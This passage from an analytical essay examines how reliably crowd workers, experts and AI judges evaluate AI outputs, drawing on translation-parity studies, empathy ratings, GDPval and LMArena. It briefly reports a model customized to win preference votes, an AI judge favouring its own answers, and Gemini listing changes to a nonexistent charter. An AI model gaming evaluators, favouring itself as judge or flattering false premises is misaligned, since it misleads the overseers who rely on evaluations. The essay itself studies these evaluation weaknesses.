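A clear rule can produce nearly perfect agreement. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) examined data from a 2025 translation competition whose annotators had to score any translation in the wrong language or variety as zero. About 60% of the translations into Egyptian Arabic were actually in Modern Standard Arabic. Human annotators spotted this consistently, and Krippendorff's alpha was above 0.90 for every type of text. AI judges with the same instruction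 gave these translations high scores. The high alpha mostly shows that people can tell the two varieties apart, and is poor evidence that they would find subtle errors in real Egyptian Arabic.

Better guidelines may not help where experts cannot put their criteria into words. Lin and colleagues asked their nine experts to write down how they scored, then used the answers to adapt a small AI model to predict each expert's scores. For seven of the nine, the predictions were less accurate with the written criteria than with information about the expert's background alone. The model may have used the criteria badly, so the result is only weak evidence about the experts.

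### Skill and taste across 70 language pairs

Almaghout and colleagues also ran their own annotation project on translations of web pages in 70 language pairs. Each pair had 50 to 200 passages, mostly a paragraph or longer, and two people marked the errors in every passage. The scores counted 5 for a major error, 1 for a minor one and 0.1 for punctuation. Only a few pairs, including Russian to English and Chinese to English, reached an alpha of 0.667, a common threshold for tentative conclusions. The researchers acknowledge that this threshold may be unrealistic for such a difficult task.

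Average agreement was lowest for the 32 language pairs that do not include English. All 70 pairs used the same annotation scheme, so vague instructions probably don't explain the gap. Almaghout and colleagues suspect problems with the annotators' expertise or training, which would make this a case of evaluator limits. They also describe these pairs as mostly low-resource, meaning little translated text exists for them, but all 32 are drawn from eight major languages, including German, French, Japanese and Chinese. A shortage of people who can judge, for example, a translation from German into Japanese seems a better explanation.

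In the study, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the human annotators significantly better than they agreed with each other for 20 of the 32 pairs, and the reverse was true for two. We would expect this if both people were judging the same underlying quality with some random error. If they had firm but different tastes, the AI would find it harder to match both, unless its scores happened to fall between theirs.

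For English to Hindi and English to Thai, agreement between the two human rounds was close to chance or worse, and Gemini agreed much better with one round than with the other. Almaghout and colleagues suggest using such gaps to flag faulty rounds for investigation. This check is easy to run, but the round that matches the AI is not necessarily the better one, because annotators who used an AI tool without saying so would also agree with Gemini.

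Annotators in the study agreed more about omissions, which a reader of both languages can verify, than about awkward style, which is a matter of taste. The study measures agreement on marked errors with F1, which is twice the number of matching marks divided by the total number of marks by both people. Across the 70 pairs, F1 was 0.24 for omissions and 0.13 for awkward style. In an older data set, the figures were 0.36 and 0.19. Frequency doesn't explain the difference, because annotators marked awkwardness more often than omissions, and common categories usually get a higher F1.

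Taste therefore seems to add to disagreement, but it cannot be the whole cause. Even for omissions, most of one annotator's marks had no match among the other's. Whether a sentence is missing from a translation is rarely a matter of opinion, so many of these mismatches were probably oversights. Agreement on grammar was also low, with an F1 of only 0.10 across the 70 pairs, even though grammar has rules. Annotators may have put the same error in different categories.

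Almaghout and colleagues warn that as translation improves, minor errors increasingly decide which system is best, and that people agree less about minor errors than major ones. The evidence for lower agreement on minor errors is mixed. In the older data set, agreement (F1) was 0.45 for major errors and 0.33 for minor ones, but across the 70 pairs it was 0.20 for major and 0.27 for minor.

The contrast between facts and judgement is sharper in scientific peer review. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had scientists and AI models assess comments from reviews of papers in Nature-family journals. Scientists agreed with each other at 0.44 (Gwet's AC1) on whether a comment was significant, and models agreed with scientists at 0.43 to 0.55. Models and scientists agreed more on whether a comment was correct, at 0.77 to 0.86. Some of this gap may come from the measure, because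 AC1 rises when most items get the same label. The models also agreed with each other about significance at 0.83 to 0.88, but judges who share a convention can agree strongly even when a question has no clear right answer.

Lin and colleagues report a similar divide for business proposals, but their evidence is weaker. Their AI model matched the experts' scores 33% to 36% of the time on technical validity, market size and specificity, but only 4% to 10% of the time on competitive advantage, need and innovativeness. They conclude that questions a reader can answer from the proposal itself are easier than those that need outside knowledge or values. But market size had one of the higher match rates, and they had earlier listed it among the questions that often need outside knowledge. A 4% match rate is also worse than random guessing on any ordinary rating scale. This suggests that the model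 consistently scored too high or too low, which could happen even if the experts shared a standard.

### Professional graders near parity

GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, shows how much experts disagree when AI outputs approach their own standard. The 71% agreement that Patwardhan and colleagues report between graders (70.8% before rounding) gives half credit when one grader declares a tie and the other picks a winner. If a preference for the AI's work counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a preference for the human's as 0, the agreement between two graders is

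A = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

averaged over all pairs of grades for the same piece of work. Identical verdicts may therefore be less common than 70.8% suggests.

Agreement was highest for the weaker models. Patwardhan and colleagues explain that weaker work is easier to tell apart from a professional's and that graders choose it less often. A low win rate raises the agreement expected by chance. Ignoring ties, chance agreement is 82% for a model that wins 10% of comparisons and 50% for one that wins half.

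Chance agreement rises again once models win most comparisons against professionals. Patwardhan and colleagues report in a 2026 poster that the best model now wins or ties about 74% of these comparisons. At a 74% win rate, chance agreement would be about 62%. A company could mistake that rise for better grading.

Vague tasks account for only a small part of the disagreement. Graders rated 89% of the tasks as well specified. Even if they had agreed only half the time on the other 11%, those tasks would contribute about 5.5 of the 29.2 points of disagreement. The graders may have overlooked some ambiguity, as the engineers who reviewed the programming benchmark did. Carelessness also seems unlikely to be the main cause. Each comparison took over an hour, and according to the conference version by Patwardhan and colleagues, staff monitored handling times and reviewers flagged low-effort work.

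That version repeats the 70.8% figure, and the poster gives no new one, so it is unclear how well professionals agree about the models that now beat them. A separate version of the benchmark by the testing company Artificial Analysis does not clarify this. Its first generation used an AI model as the judge, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*.

Most of the disagreement could still come from either differences in taste or graders' inability to judge the work. Graders considered style and layout as well as accuracy, so one may reasonably prefer a well-presented report and another a plainer one with better analysis. But a grader may also prefer the well-presented report because they missed a wrong calculation in it. GDPval's graders gave written reasons for their choices, which researchers could use to tell these cases apart. If one grader names an error, the researchers could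 show it to the grader who preferred that piece of work and ask for a new verdict. A grader who switches had probably missed the error, while one who accepts the error but keeps the same preference is weighing the work differently.

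## When crowd workers and experts reach different verdicts

Developers often collect ratings from crowd workers, who are paid to judge outputs but have no professional training in the subject. Experts are slower and cost more, but they can judge a sample of the same outputs. If crowd workers approve many outputs that experts reject, they may be missing errors that experts still find.

### Comparing the two groups

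Crowd workers and experts should see the same outputs and answer the same question on the same scale, without knowing which system produced each output or what the other group decided. Their average scores show which group is more generous, and their rankings show whether that changes which model they would choose. A crowd that scores every system one point too high will still pick the best one, but it may pass a system that experts would hold back.

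For approve-or-reject verdicts, the gap depends on the model's error rate p and on each group's detection rate d and false alarm rate f:

crowd approval − expert approval = p(d_expert − d_crowd) + (1−p)(f_expert − f_crowd)

Suppose the evaluators in the running example are crowd workers. Suppose also that experts catch 90% of the older model's errors and 80% of the newer model's, and that both groups reject 10% of correct outputs.

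| | Older model | Newer model | Newer model, experts failing too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd detection rate | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Expert detection rate | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Crowd approval rate | 69% | 85.5% | 85.5% |
| Expert approval rate | 66% | 79.5% | 85.5% |
| Gap | 3 points | 6 points | 0 points |

The gap between how many errors crowd workers and experts find can double while experts still find most of them. The company then has time to retrain its raters or give the work to experts. But the gap can also close because experts start to miss as many errors as the crowd does, and a company that watched only the gap would think the crowd had recovered. Professional raters overturned claims, based on amateur ratings, that machine translation had reached human parity, but only because they still saw errors the amateurs missed. In medicine, some physicians already struggle to improve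 a model's answers by editing them.

The two groups' approval rates also differ by only 6 points, even though the crowd misses 60% of the newer model's errors and the experts miss 20%. Detecting a difference that small with the usual statistical confidence takes about 500 outputs, each judged by one crowd worker and one expert.

A gap also doesn't prove that the crowd missed anything. The same 6-point gap would appear if experts caught no more errors than the crowd but rejected 17% of correct outputs instead of 10%. Even in the example, where experts are better, only about half of the outputs that a crowd worker approves and an expert rejects are wrong. Somebody has to examine the disputed outputs to find out which group was right.

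### Ratings of empathy

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compares crowd workers, experts and AI judges on 200 text conversations in which one person described a personal problem and another offered support. Fifty conversations came from each of four data sets, and each set had its own questionnaire. The 21 questions covered, for example, how far the supporter validated the other person's emotions or gave unsolicited advice. The study tests how well each group judges empathy, but people wrote all the supportive replies, so its figures may not carry over to AI-written ones.

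Kumar and colleagues drew the three experts from among themselves: two professors of communication and a junior scholar. For three of the data sets, the crowd ratings came from the studies that created the data sets, and one to eleven crowd workers rated each conversation. The researchers measured agreement using weighted kappa with squared differences.

| Who is compared | Lowest kappa | Highest kappa | Median |
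|---|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 0.11 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Crowd and the experts' median score | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and the experts' median score | 0.17 | 0.86 | 0.60 |

The paper is inconsistent about the crowd's median result. Its discussion gives 0.20, but its question-by-question results, which range from 0.12 to 0.70, have a median of 0.33, so 0.20 looks like a mistake.

Crowd workers gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. On three of the 21, a higher score is harsher because the question asks about a fault, such as dismissing the other person's emotions. The crowd was therefore more generous on at least 15 questions. But many of the questions overlap heavily, so this is weaker evidence than the same number of separate results would be.

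Crowd workers' higher scores alone cannot explain the low kappa. If they had scored every reply exactly one standard deviation higher than the experts did, weighted kappa would still be 0.67. It would drop to 0.33 only if the gap were two standard deviations, which is hard to reach on scales of three to seven points. Crowd workers must also have disagreed with the experts about which replies were better.

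Crowd workers and experts agreed more on questions about visible behaviour. Kappa was 0.43 and 0.51 on the two questions about whether the supporter explored the other person's experiences, usually by asking questions. It was only 0.14 to 0.20 on six questions about whether a reply would make its recipient feel understood, accepted or cared for. In one conversation, the supporter wrote "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive, but one crowd worker marked it as validating and another as showing understanding. At least one crowd worker made a similar judgement in 48% of the conversations that the experts found dismissive, whereas no two experts disagreed in this way.

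Kumar and colleagues suggest that crowd workers put in less effort or gave supporters credit for good intentions. Crowd workers on one data set still fell short of the experts' level after an hour of training, and averaging several crowd ratings did not close the gap either.

The AI judges came much closer to the experts. Gemini reached the experts' median agreement of 0.58 on 15 of the 21 questions, while the crowd reached it on one. But Gemini had more help, because its instructions explained the researchers' view of empathic communication and included three examples with expert scores. Kumar and colleagues also compared its ratings with the median of three experts' ratings, which is steadier than a single expert's, so its score of 0.60 doesn't mean that it outperformed the experts. Gemini did worst on dismissed emotions, a question that would matter a lot to a company screening a support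 chatbot for harm. Its kappa there was 0.17, compared with 0.35 to 0.51 between experts.

AI judges have done worse elsewhere. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), a frontier model without expert calibration agreed far less with expert consensus on every measure, and repeated changes to its instructions did not close the gap. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) had AI judges repeat medical specialists' blind comparisons. The judges mostly agreed with the specialists about the best system but not about the order of the rest. On Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.47, Claude Opus 4.8 0.27 and GPT-5.5 −0.20. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers. An AI judge that replaces a failing crowd should therefore also be checked against experts.

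### Confidence, length and citations

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether the tone of AI outputs affects crowd workers' verdicts. They had models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound cautious or authoritative. Crowd workers marked the errors in each output. The researchers then carefully checked a subset themselves to estimate the true error rate.

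The last column divides the crowd's figure by the researchers' figure. The result is the largest share of errors the crowd could have caught, assuming all its reports were right and the subset was typical.

| Tone | Factual errors reported by crowd | Factual errors found by researchers | Most the crowd can have caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% of outputs | 12.5% | 57% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
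| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The crowd reported the fewest errors in the outputs with an authoritative tone, which contained the most. The researchers' percentages seem to be based on roughly 50 to 60 outputs per tone, so the rise from 20.3% to 24.6% could reflect a difference of as few as two outputs. The researchers also knew what they expected to find. But these problems are too small to explain why the crowd reported only about a tenth as many errors as the researchers did.

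Inattention doesn't explain the disagreement either. In an earlier round, Hosking and colleagues sometimes swapped in an answer to a different question, and crowd workers rated it below the other answer more than 97% of the time. The workers had instructions to look facts up, but the pay rates imply that they typically spent under three minutes on each pair of outputs. They also marked the swapped answers as less factual, although an answer to the wrong question can still be true. Their general impression of an answer apparently affected how they judged its facts. Agreement between raters did not reveal this problem. Gwet's AC1 was 0.64 for factual errors, which Hosking and colleagues describe as good.

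Raters also preferred longer answers, until the text became repetitive. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2025) tested deliberately flawed answers and found that evaluators rated those with factual errors above those that were too short or ungrammatical. Scoring factual accuracy separately from other qualities noticeably improved the AI judges' verdicts but did not significantly improve the crowd's.

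Some of these cues are informative. Hosking and colleagues found factual errors in 18.6% of the outputs with complex language and 25% of those with simple language, so a rater who trusted complex language would have been right slightly more often. The cues become misleading when a system can produce them without the quality that used to accompany them.

Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, looked for the same tendencies with newer chatbots and better-educated raters. Three academics evaluated the chatbots' answers in three rounds. Two more first judged the answers themselves, then studied the three evaluators' scores and comments. The evaluators gave more credit to answers that were long, formally structured and full of references, and often missed irrelevant or broken references. One evaluator complained that a clear and complete answer was too brief.

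In the third round, the prompts contained false assumptions. One asked about changes to a nonexistent UNESCO charter on AI education. Gemini correctly replied that there was no such charter, then listed changes anyway, and none of the evaluators objected. The study is small and mostly qualitative, and it did not vary length while keeping the content the same, so it can't establish that length caused the higher scores. It does suggest that an academic background does little to help people judge answers outside their own field.

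The evidence is mixed on whether voters favour accurate citations. *Search Arena* (2025) analysed public votes on AI systems that search the web. Citations that supported a claim raised an answer's chances of winning (coefficient 0.29), but irrelevant citations helped almost as much (0.27), and citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. Voters on *SciArena* (2025), a platform for questions about scientific literature, clearly preferred citations that matched the claims. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that people preferred fewer but more varied citations and rated answers lower when the in-text citations did not match the reference list. Longer answers still had a large advantage of about 21 points in win rate.

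These results may differ partly because voters can see a mismatched reference list on the page but have to open a source to learn that it is irrelevant. Scientific platforms also probably attract voters who know the literature.

### Votes on public leaderboards

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, lets any visitor type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Its ranking uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength β and assumes that

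P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B))

Early crowd votes agreed well with expert raters' verdicts. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, estimated how much style contributed to the votes. They added a term for each style feature to the difference in strength between the two AI models, so that they could attribute some wins to style. For length, the feature is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their combined length, which is 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens (word fragments) but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40.

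Length affected votes far more than headings, bold text or lists did. After correction for these features, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most frontier models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. *SciArena* lists length coefficients of 0.25 for Chatbot Arena, 0.33 for Search Arena and 0.14 for its own voters. If these refer to a difference of one standard deviation, the longer of two otherwise equal answers would win about 56%, 58% and 54% of the time, respectively. An advantage this small is enough to reorder models with similar scores.

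Li and colleagues acknowledge that the correction is observational. Longer answers may be better, for example because they show the reasoning, in which case the correction unfairly penalises them. It also can't account for errors that voters missed, so a model that invents facts in short, plain sentences keeps the votes it won that way.

In April 2025, Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on LMArena, where it ranked second, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Meta released a different version to the public. Meta had labelled its entry experimental, but LMArena said in a statement, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced, that Meta should have made clear that it was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena changed its rules and published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The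 Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the answers in them as longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons.

The released version ranked below several older models. In an interview Willison quotes, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said it was "further down" because Meta hadn't tuned it for the leaderboard. The two versions show how far tuning for votes can move a model in the rankings, but nobody had experts judge the same answers, so we can't tell how many of the extra votes went to worse answers. LMArena later extended its style correction to emojis and emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*.

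In November 2025, LMArena added a ranking based only on the hardest prompts from expert users. Its *Studying the Frontier* compares the expert and general rankings for 139 models, with both rankings corrected for style. Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 were nearly tied in the general ranking, at 1460 and 1465 points, but Opus led by 105 points in the expert ranking, 1545 to 1440. On the usual scale for such scores, that lead means Opus would win about 65% of direct comparisons on these prompts, compared with slightly under half in the general ranking.

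LMArena attributes the difference to experts' higher standards, but the prompts also differed. In voting data from the company Scale, Scale Labs rated 61.2% of medical professionals' prompts in their own field as high difficulty, and 50.7% of legal professionals' prompts. Opus may be better at hard problems, which any voter might have noticed. LMArena could separate the two explanations by showing ordinary voters the expert prompts and answers and checking whether they also prefer Opus.

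### Expert bias and matters of taste

Treating experts as the standard assumes that they are right, but people with the same training can share the same mistakes. In the empathy study, one of the professors had trained the junior scholar, and the paper introduced one of the four questionnaires. This doesn't seem to have inflated agreement much, since the median kappa for the three pairs of experts ranged only from 0.54 to 0.60. All three experts may still apply a theory of good support that support seekers don't share.

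In one data set that Kumar and colleagues analyzed, the people who had described their problems also rated how the replies made them feel. On six questions, crowd workers agreed with these support-seekers more than experts did, with a median kappa of 0.33 compared with 0.11. The researchers suspect that support-seekers and crowd workers were both being polite, which would make their scores similar without making them accurate.

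Politeness may well explain part of the difference, but several of the questions were about how a reply would make its recipient feel, and the recipient is the best authority on that. The experts predicted those feelings poorly. Their verdict deserves more weight on whether the supporter asked questions or gave advice, which anyone can check in the text.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) compared fiction excerpts by trained writers with AI imitations of the same authors. When the AI worked from instructions and examples, expert readers preferred the human excerpt for quality in about 83% of comparisons, and lay readers did so in 44%. After the developers trained the AI further on each author's books, those figures fell to about 38% and 31%. The gap between the groups shrank from 38.7 points to 6.7, almost entirely because the experts changed their verdicts.

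Preferences alone can't show whether the AI became a better writer or only lost the clichés and awkward phrases that experts had used to recognise it. The gap between expert and general readers may not have closed completely. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) reports a similar experiment with 28 trained and 516 general readers. After the AI had such training, its estimated chance of winning on quality was 58% with trained readers and 70% with general readers. A 12-point difference would be easy to miss in the other study, which had only 90 comparisons per group at that stage.

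## Claims of human parity in machine translation that were overturned

Machine translation is the best-documented case of evaluators missing a difference that others could see. In March 2018, Microsoft researchers announced that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did. Within months, two other teams re-evaluated the same translations with different evaluators and better methods, and found that the professionals' translations were still better.

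### Microsoft's test

Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018), in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, considered two definitions of human parity. Under the first, a machine reaches parity if a bilingual person judges its translation to be as good as a human's. They used the second, under which a machine reaches parity if people's scores for its translations of a test set show no statistically significant difference from their scores for human translations of the same text. They noted that a machine that reaches parity can still make errors, and that a result for Chinese news may not hold for other languages or subjects.

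The text came from the 2017 edition of the annual contest at WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, where research groups translate the same documents. Bilingual crowd workers saw one Chinese sentence and one English translation at a time, in random order, and used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning. Because some people score more harshly than others, the researchers also expressed each score in standard deviations above or below the worker's average.

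| Translation | Average score | Standardised score |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's best system | 69.0 | 0.237 |
| New human translation | 68.5 | 0.220 |
| Google's translation, corrected by people | 67.3 | 0.141 |
| WMT's original human translation | 62.1 | −0.115 |
| Google Translate | 54.1 | −0.468 |

The difference between the first two rows is not significant, so by the second definition Microsoft had reached parity. Its researchers were careful to run the test three times on the same sentences and once on each of three other samples, and to exclude workers who failed to notice deliberately damaged translations.

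A shortage of ratings probably doesn't explain the tie. Each translation in the table received at least 1,827 scores, enough to distinguish the new human translation from the corrected Google one, although they were only 1.2 points apart. But mostly the same workers scored the same sentences three times, so the scores provide less evidence than the same number of independent scores would.

WMT's original human translation scored almost 7 points below Microsoft's system. If it had been the only human translation used for comparison, the test would have supported a claim that the machine was better than people. Hassan and colleagues complain that reference translations are sometimes very poor, partly because their translators often start from online machine translation.

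### Whole articles and single sentences

Microsoft published its data, so other researchers could test the claim on the same material. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) compared the new human translation with the output of Microsoft's best system. They hired professional translators to choose the better version or declare a tie. Four judged adequacy, or how well each version expressed the Chinese. Another four judged fluency and saw only the English. Both groups judged isolated sentences and whole articles, which averaged about eight sentences.

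| | Preferred machine | Tie | Preferred human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy, single sentences | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| Adequacy, whole articles | 37% | 11% | 52% |
| Fluency, single sentences | 32% | 17% | 51% |
| Fluency, whole articles | 22% | 29% | 50% |

The professionals had no significant preference when they judged the adequacy of single sentences, so hiring experts was not enough to reveal the difference. They preferred the human translation when they read whole articles. Excluding ties, the human translation won 46% of the sentence comparisons and 58% of the article comparisons. A gap that large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time if all the judgements were independent, but they were not fully independent because several translators judged the same texts.

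The professionals preferred the human translation's fluency even in single sentences. Läubli and colleagues suspect that machine translations look better next to the source because they follow it more literally. Most of the translators who saw the Chinese source were native Chinese speakers, which may have made them more tolerant of literal English.

A six-sentence article about an app shows what raters of single sentences can miss. The human translator always called the app "WeChat Move the Car", but Microsoft's system called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move" in different places. A bilingual rater could spot the mistake in "Twitter" from one sentence, because the Chinese name refers to WeChat. The other two names look reasonable until someone reads the whole article and sees that one app has three names. Microsoft's system translated each sentence separately, so it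 could not keep the name consistent, and evaluators who also judged each sentence separately could not penalise it for this.

Läubli and colleagues spent only about $1,700 on translators for the check, paying nine of them an average of $188.75 each. The total includes payment to one translator who failed to spot nonsense items and whose judgements they therefore discarded.

### Original Chinese and professional raters

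In *Attaining the Unattainable?*, Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) found a different problem in the test set. Only half of its 2,001 sentences were originally written in Chinese. WMT's organisers had translated the rest from English articles, so Microsoft's system was translating them back into English. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing. In samples of equal length, the original Chinese had a 13% higher ratio of distinct words to total words than the translated Chinese.

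Toral and colleagues reanalysed the scores Microsoft had collected. The human translation led by about 5 points out of 100 on sentences originally written in Chinese, but not on the others. That lead was of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.06 in one model and below 0.05 in another). The crowd workers had apparently noticed some of the difference, but averaging over both halves of the test set hid it.

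In a new evaluation, Toral and colleagues had five people rank the human translation, Microsoft's and Google's for each sentence. Two were professional translators and three were bilingual researchers in language technology. They read the sentences in order, with the previous and next source sentences in view. The study used TrueSkill, a method that turns wins and losses into a strength score for each competitor. On articles originally in Chinese, the professionals' rankings produced scores of 2.25 for the human translation and 1.20 for Microsoft's, a significant difference. The non-professionals' rankings produced scores of 1.32 and 0.94, a difference that was not significant even though they had made more comparisons (2,088 against 1,785).

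The professionals also agreed with each other more, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.25 compared with 0.13. But there were only two of them, so their personal habits could explain part of the difference.

### The claims from 2019

By 2019, WMT used only texts originally written in the source language and showed sentences in their natural order, but its raters were still crowd workers and machine translation researchers. The contest produced new claims that machines had matched human translators from German to English and from English to Russian, and had outperformed them from English to German.

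*Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (Toral, 2020) tested all three on 20 articles per direction. The 14 evaluators saw the neighbouring sentences and could open the whole source article. Some were professional translators, and the others were native speakers of the target language with advanced knowledge of the source language.

German to English needed two comparisons because there were two human translations. WMT's raters had judged the machine's output and the second human translation against the first human translation, the reference. The machine's wording overlapped with the reference much more than the second translation's did, so raters may have marked down the second translation just for being different.

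The table shows how often evaluators preferred the human translation, leaving out ties. The 95% intervals treat judgements as independent, so they are somewhat too narrow.

| Comparison with the machine | Claim at WMT 2019 | Professionals | Non-translators |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | Machine better | 51% (47–56%) | 46% |
| English to Russian | Equal | 55% (52–58%) | 56% |
| German to English, reference | None | 48% (44–52%) | 27% |
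| German to English, second translation | Equal | 60% (56–64%) | 22% |

Toral rejects every claim except parity from English to German, where the machine had been claimed to beat the human translation but was only level with it. From German to English, professionals rated the machine level with the reference translation but clearly below a second human translation, so the result depended on which translator's work the machine was compared with.

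The one parity claim that was not overturned, for English to German, deserves as much suspicion as the others. Its interval, 47% to 56%, includes the 55% preference that refuted parity in Russian. Professionals may have had the same slight preference for the human translation in both directions, with too few judgements in German to establish it. Toral also suggests that the English–German human translation may not have been very good.

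Non-translators detected the human advantage in Russian as well as the professionals did. From German to English, however, the only non-translator strongly preferred the machine translation, even to the one both professionals thought best. We can't generalise from one person, but strongly preferring the machine translation is a different problem from failing to see a difference.

*A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020) brought together members of both teams that had challenged Microsoft's claim. It concluded that the parity finding came from weaknesses in what was then considered best practice, and that the professional translations contained significantly fewer errors than the machine translations. It also found that perceived quality depends on how the reference translations are made. The paper recommended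 using professional translators as raters and evaluating whole documents. Toral supports these two recommendations and adds that raters should generally not judge a translation by comparing it with a reference.

### What a tie can mean

A statistical tie may mean that the translations are equally good or that the test is too weak to detect a difference. Under Microsoft's definition, both count as parity, so worse raters make parity easier to reach.

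Suppose the human translation is better for a share H of sentences and the machine's is better for the rest. If raters identify the better version with probability c, they prefer the human translation in this share of comparisons:

½ + 2(H − ½)(c − ½)

If the human translation is better for 70% of sentences, raters who are right 90% of the time will prefer it in 66% of comparisons, and about 75 comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Raters who are right 60% of the time will prefer it in only 54%, and they need about 1,200 comparisons for the same chance. With 200 comparisons, they would miss the difference about 80% of the time, and the developer could then claim parity. If raters are only guessing, more comparisons will not reveal the difference.

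A credible parity claim therefore needs two kinds of evidence. One is statistical, and researchers can provide it by deciding in advance how large a difference would matter and then showing that the data rule it out. The English–German data don't rule out a 55% preference for the human translation, so the result fails this test if a preference of that size matters.

The other is evidence that the evaluators could have seen such a difference. Microsoft's damaged translations and the nonsense items that Läubli and colleagues used were obviously bad, so they could expose inattentive raters but not raters who miss subtle errors. The corrected Google translation was a better check because Microsoft's crowd workers had to notice a small difference in quality. But they could do that from individual sentences, so their success was weak evidence that they would notice errors visible only across sentences,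 such as an app's name changing halfway through an article.

### Results from 2024 to 2026

*Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reports that human references were in the winning group for 7 of 11 language pairs in the 2024 contest. In 2025, they were in the winning group for 6 of 15. Where the human reference was outside the winning group, at least one machine had scored significantly higher.

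These wins for the machine are harder to dismiss than the 2018 tie. A noisy test easily produces a tie but rarely a significant win for the machine, so raters must have really preferred the machine's output, though they may have been wrong to prefer it.

The drop from 64% to 40% is poor evidence of a trend. With so few language pairs, it could easily be due to chance, and both the languages and the texts changed between the two years. Having more systems take part also makes it more likely that at least one will outscore the human reference.

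In the 2026 conference's contest, annotators marked errors and scored each translation from 0 to 100. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026), written by contest participants, uses the published ratings to rank 44 systems overall across 16 language pairs, counting human translations as systems. Translations that people had written from scratch came first. Machine translations that people had corrected came eighth or second, depending on how the researchers averaged the scores.

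The two rankings differ because a spoken document counted as one item, while a software document could contribute up to 37, so speech has much more weight when scores are averaged over documents than over items. People did well on speech. In the samples that Kanojia and colleagues used to compare their own entry with human work, human translations from scratch averaged 83.4 on speech and 83.8 on everything else. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 74.7 on documents that came with video or screenshots and 88.6 on documents with text alone. The human and machine scores come from different samples, so we should not compare them directly, but only the machine's scores fell sharply when the material went beyond text.

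Annotators judged the speech translations against the original video, but systems could work from an automatic transcript that contained errors. If the annotators had seen only the transcript, they would probably have missed some of the human translations' advantage, just as raters of single sentences missed that the app's name changed.

This ranking is not comparable with the figures of 7 out of 11 and 6 out of 15, because it pools all the languages, human translations existed for only six of the 16 pairs, and annotators scored different systems on different texts. It also does not show that people still beat every machine in any particular language pair.

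Parity is also becoming harder to test. In its plan for the contest, WMT (2026) encouraged translators to correct machine output and left many language pairs without a human reference translation. For those pairs, nobody can use the contest to check whether machines match human translators.

Kanojia and colleagues used automatic quality scores to select the best of up to 26 machine translations of each document. At first, fluent text in the wrong language, such as Russian instead of Kazakh, scored highest for about 150 of the 3,277 documents. The researchers fixed that problem, but the scores still barely predicted which of the selected translations the annotators would like.

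### Better machines, weak references or weak raters

Microsoft's 2018 system couldn't use the rest of the article when it translated a sentence. WMT now supplies whole documents, and current models can translate them in one go, which should make inconsistent names much rarer. Some of the recent systems that beat human references therefore probably did produce better translations.

Weak human reference translations must explain some of the other parity claims. In 2018, Microsoft's system easily beat one human translation but only tied with another. In 2019, a machine tied with one human German–English translation and lost to the other. The 2026 results also depended on the reference. When Kanojia and colleagues averaged over items, six machine systems ranked above the translations that people had made by correcting machine output, but none ranked above those written from scratch. If a contest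 had used only the corrected translations as references, its organizers could have announced that six machines had beaten humans.

The third possibility, weak raters, is harder to test because even professional translators often disagree about which translation is better. Researchers can ask experts to re-annotate the same translations, as they did in October 2026 for WMT24's English–Russian data. If the experts prefer the human translation, the original raters were probably weak. Researchers can also commission a new human translation from stronger translators. If it beats the machine translation, the original human translation was probably weak. If the machine wins in both tests, its translation is probably better, at least in every respect the experts can see.

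### Written rules for specific failures

The Last Translation Benchmark (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) replaces overall scores with written rules. Its first version, with material collected up to September 2026, contains 3,456 examples in 109 languages. Contributors submit a text that is hard to translate, a correct translation and one or more rules that describe specific mistakes. An AI model then checks a translation against each rule, and the translation passes only if it satisfies all of them.

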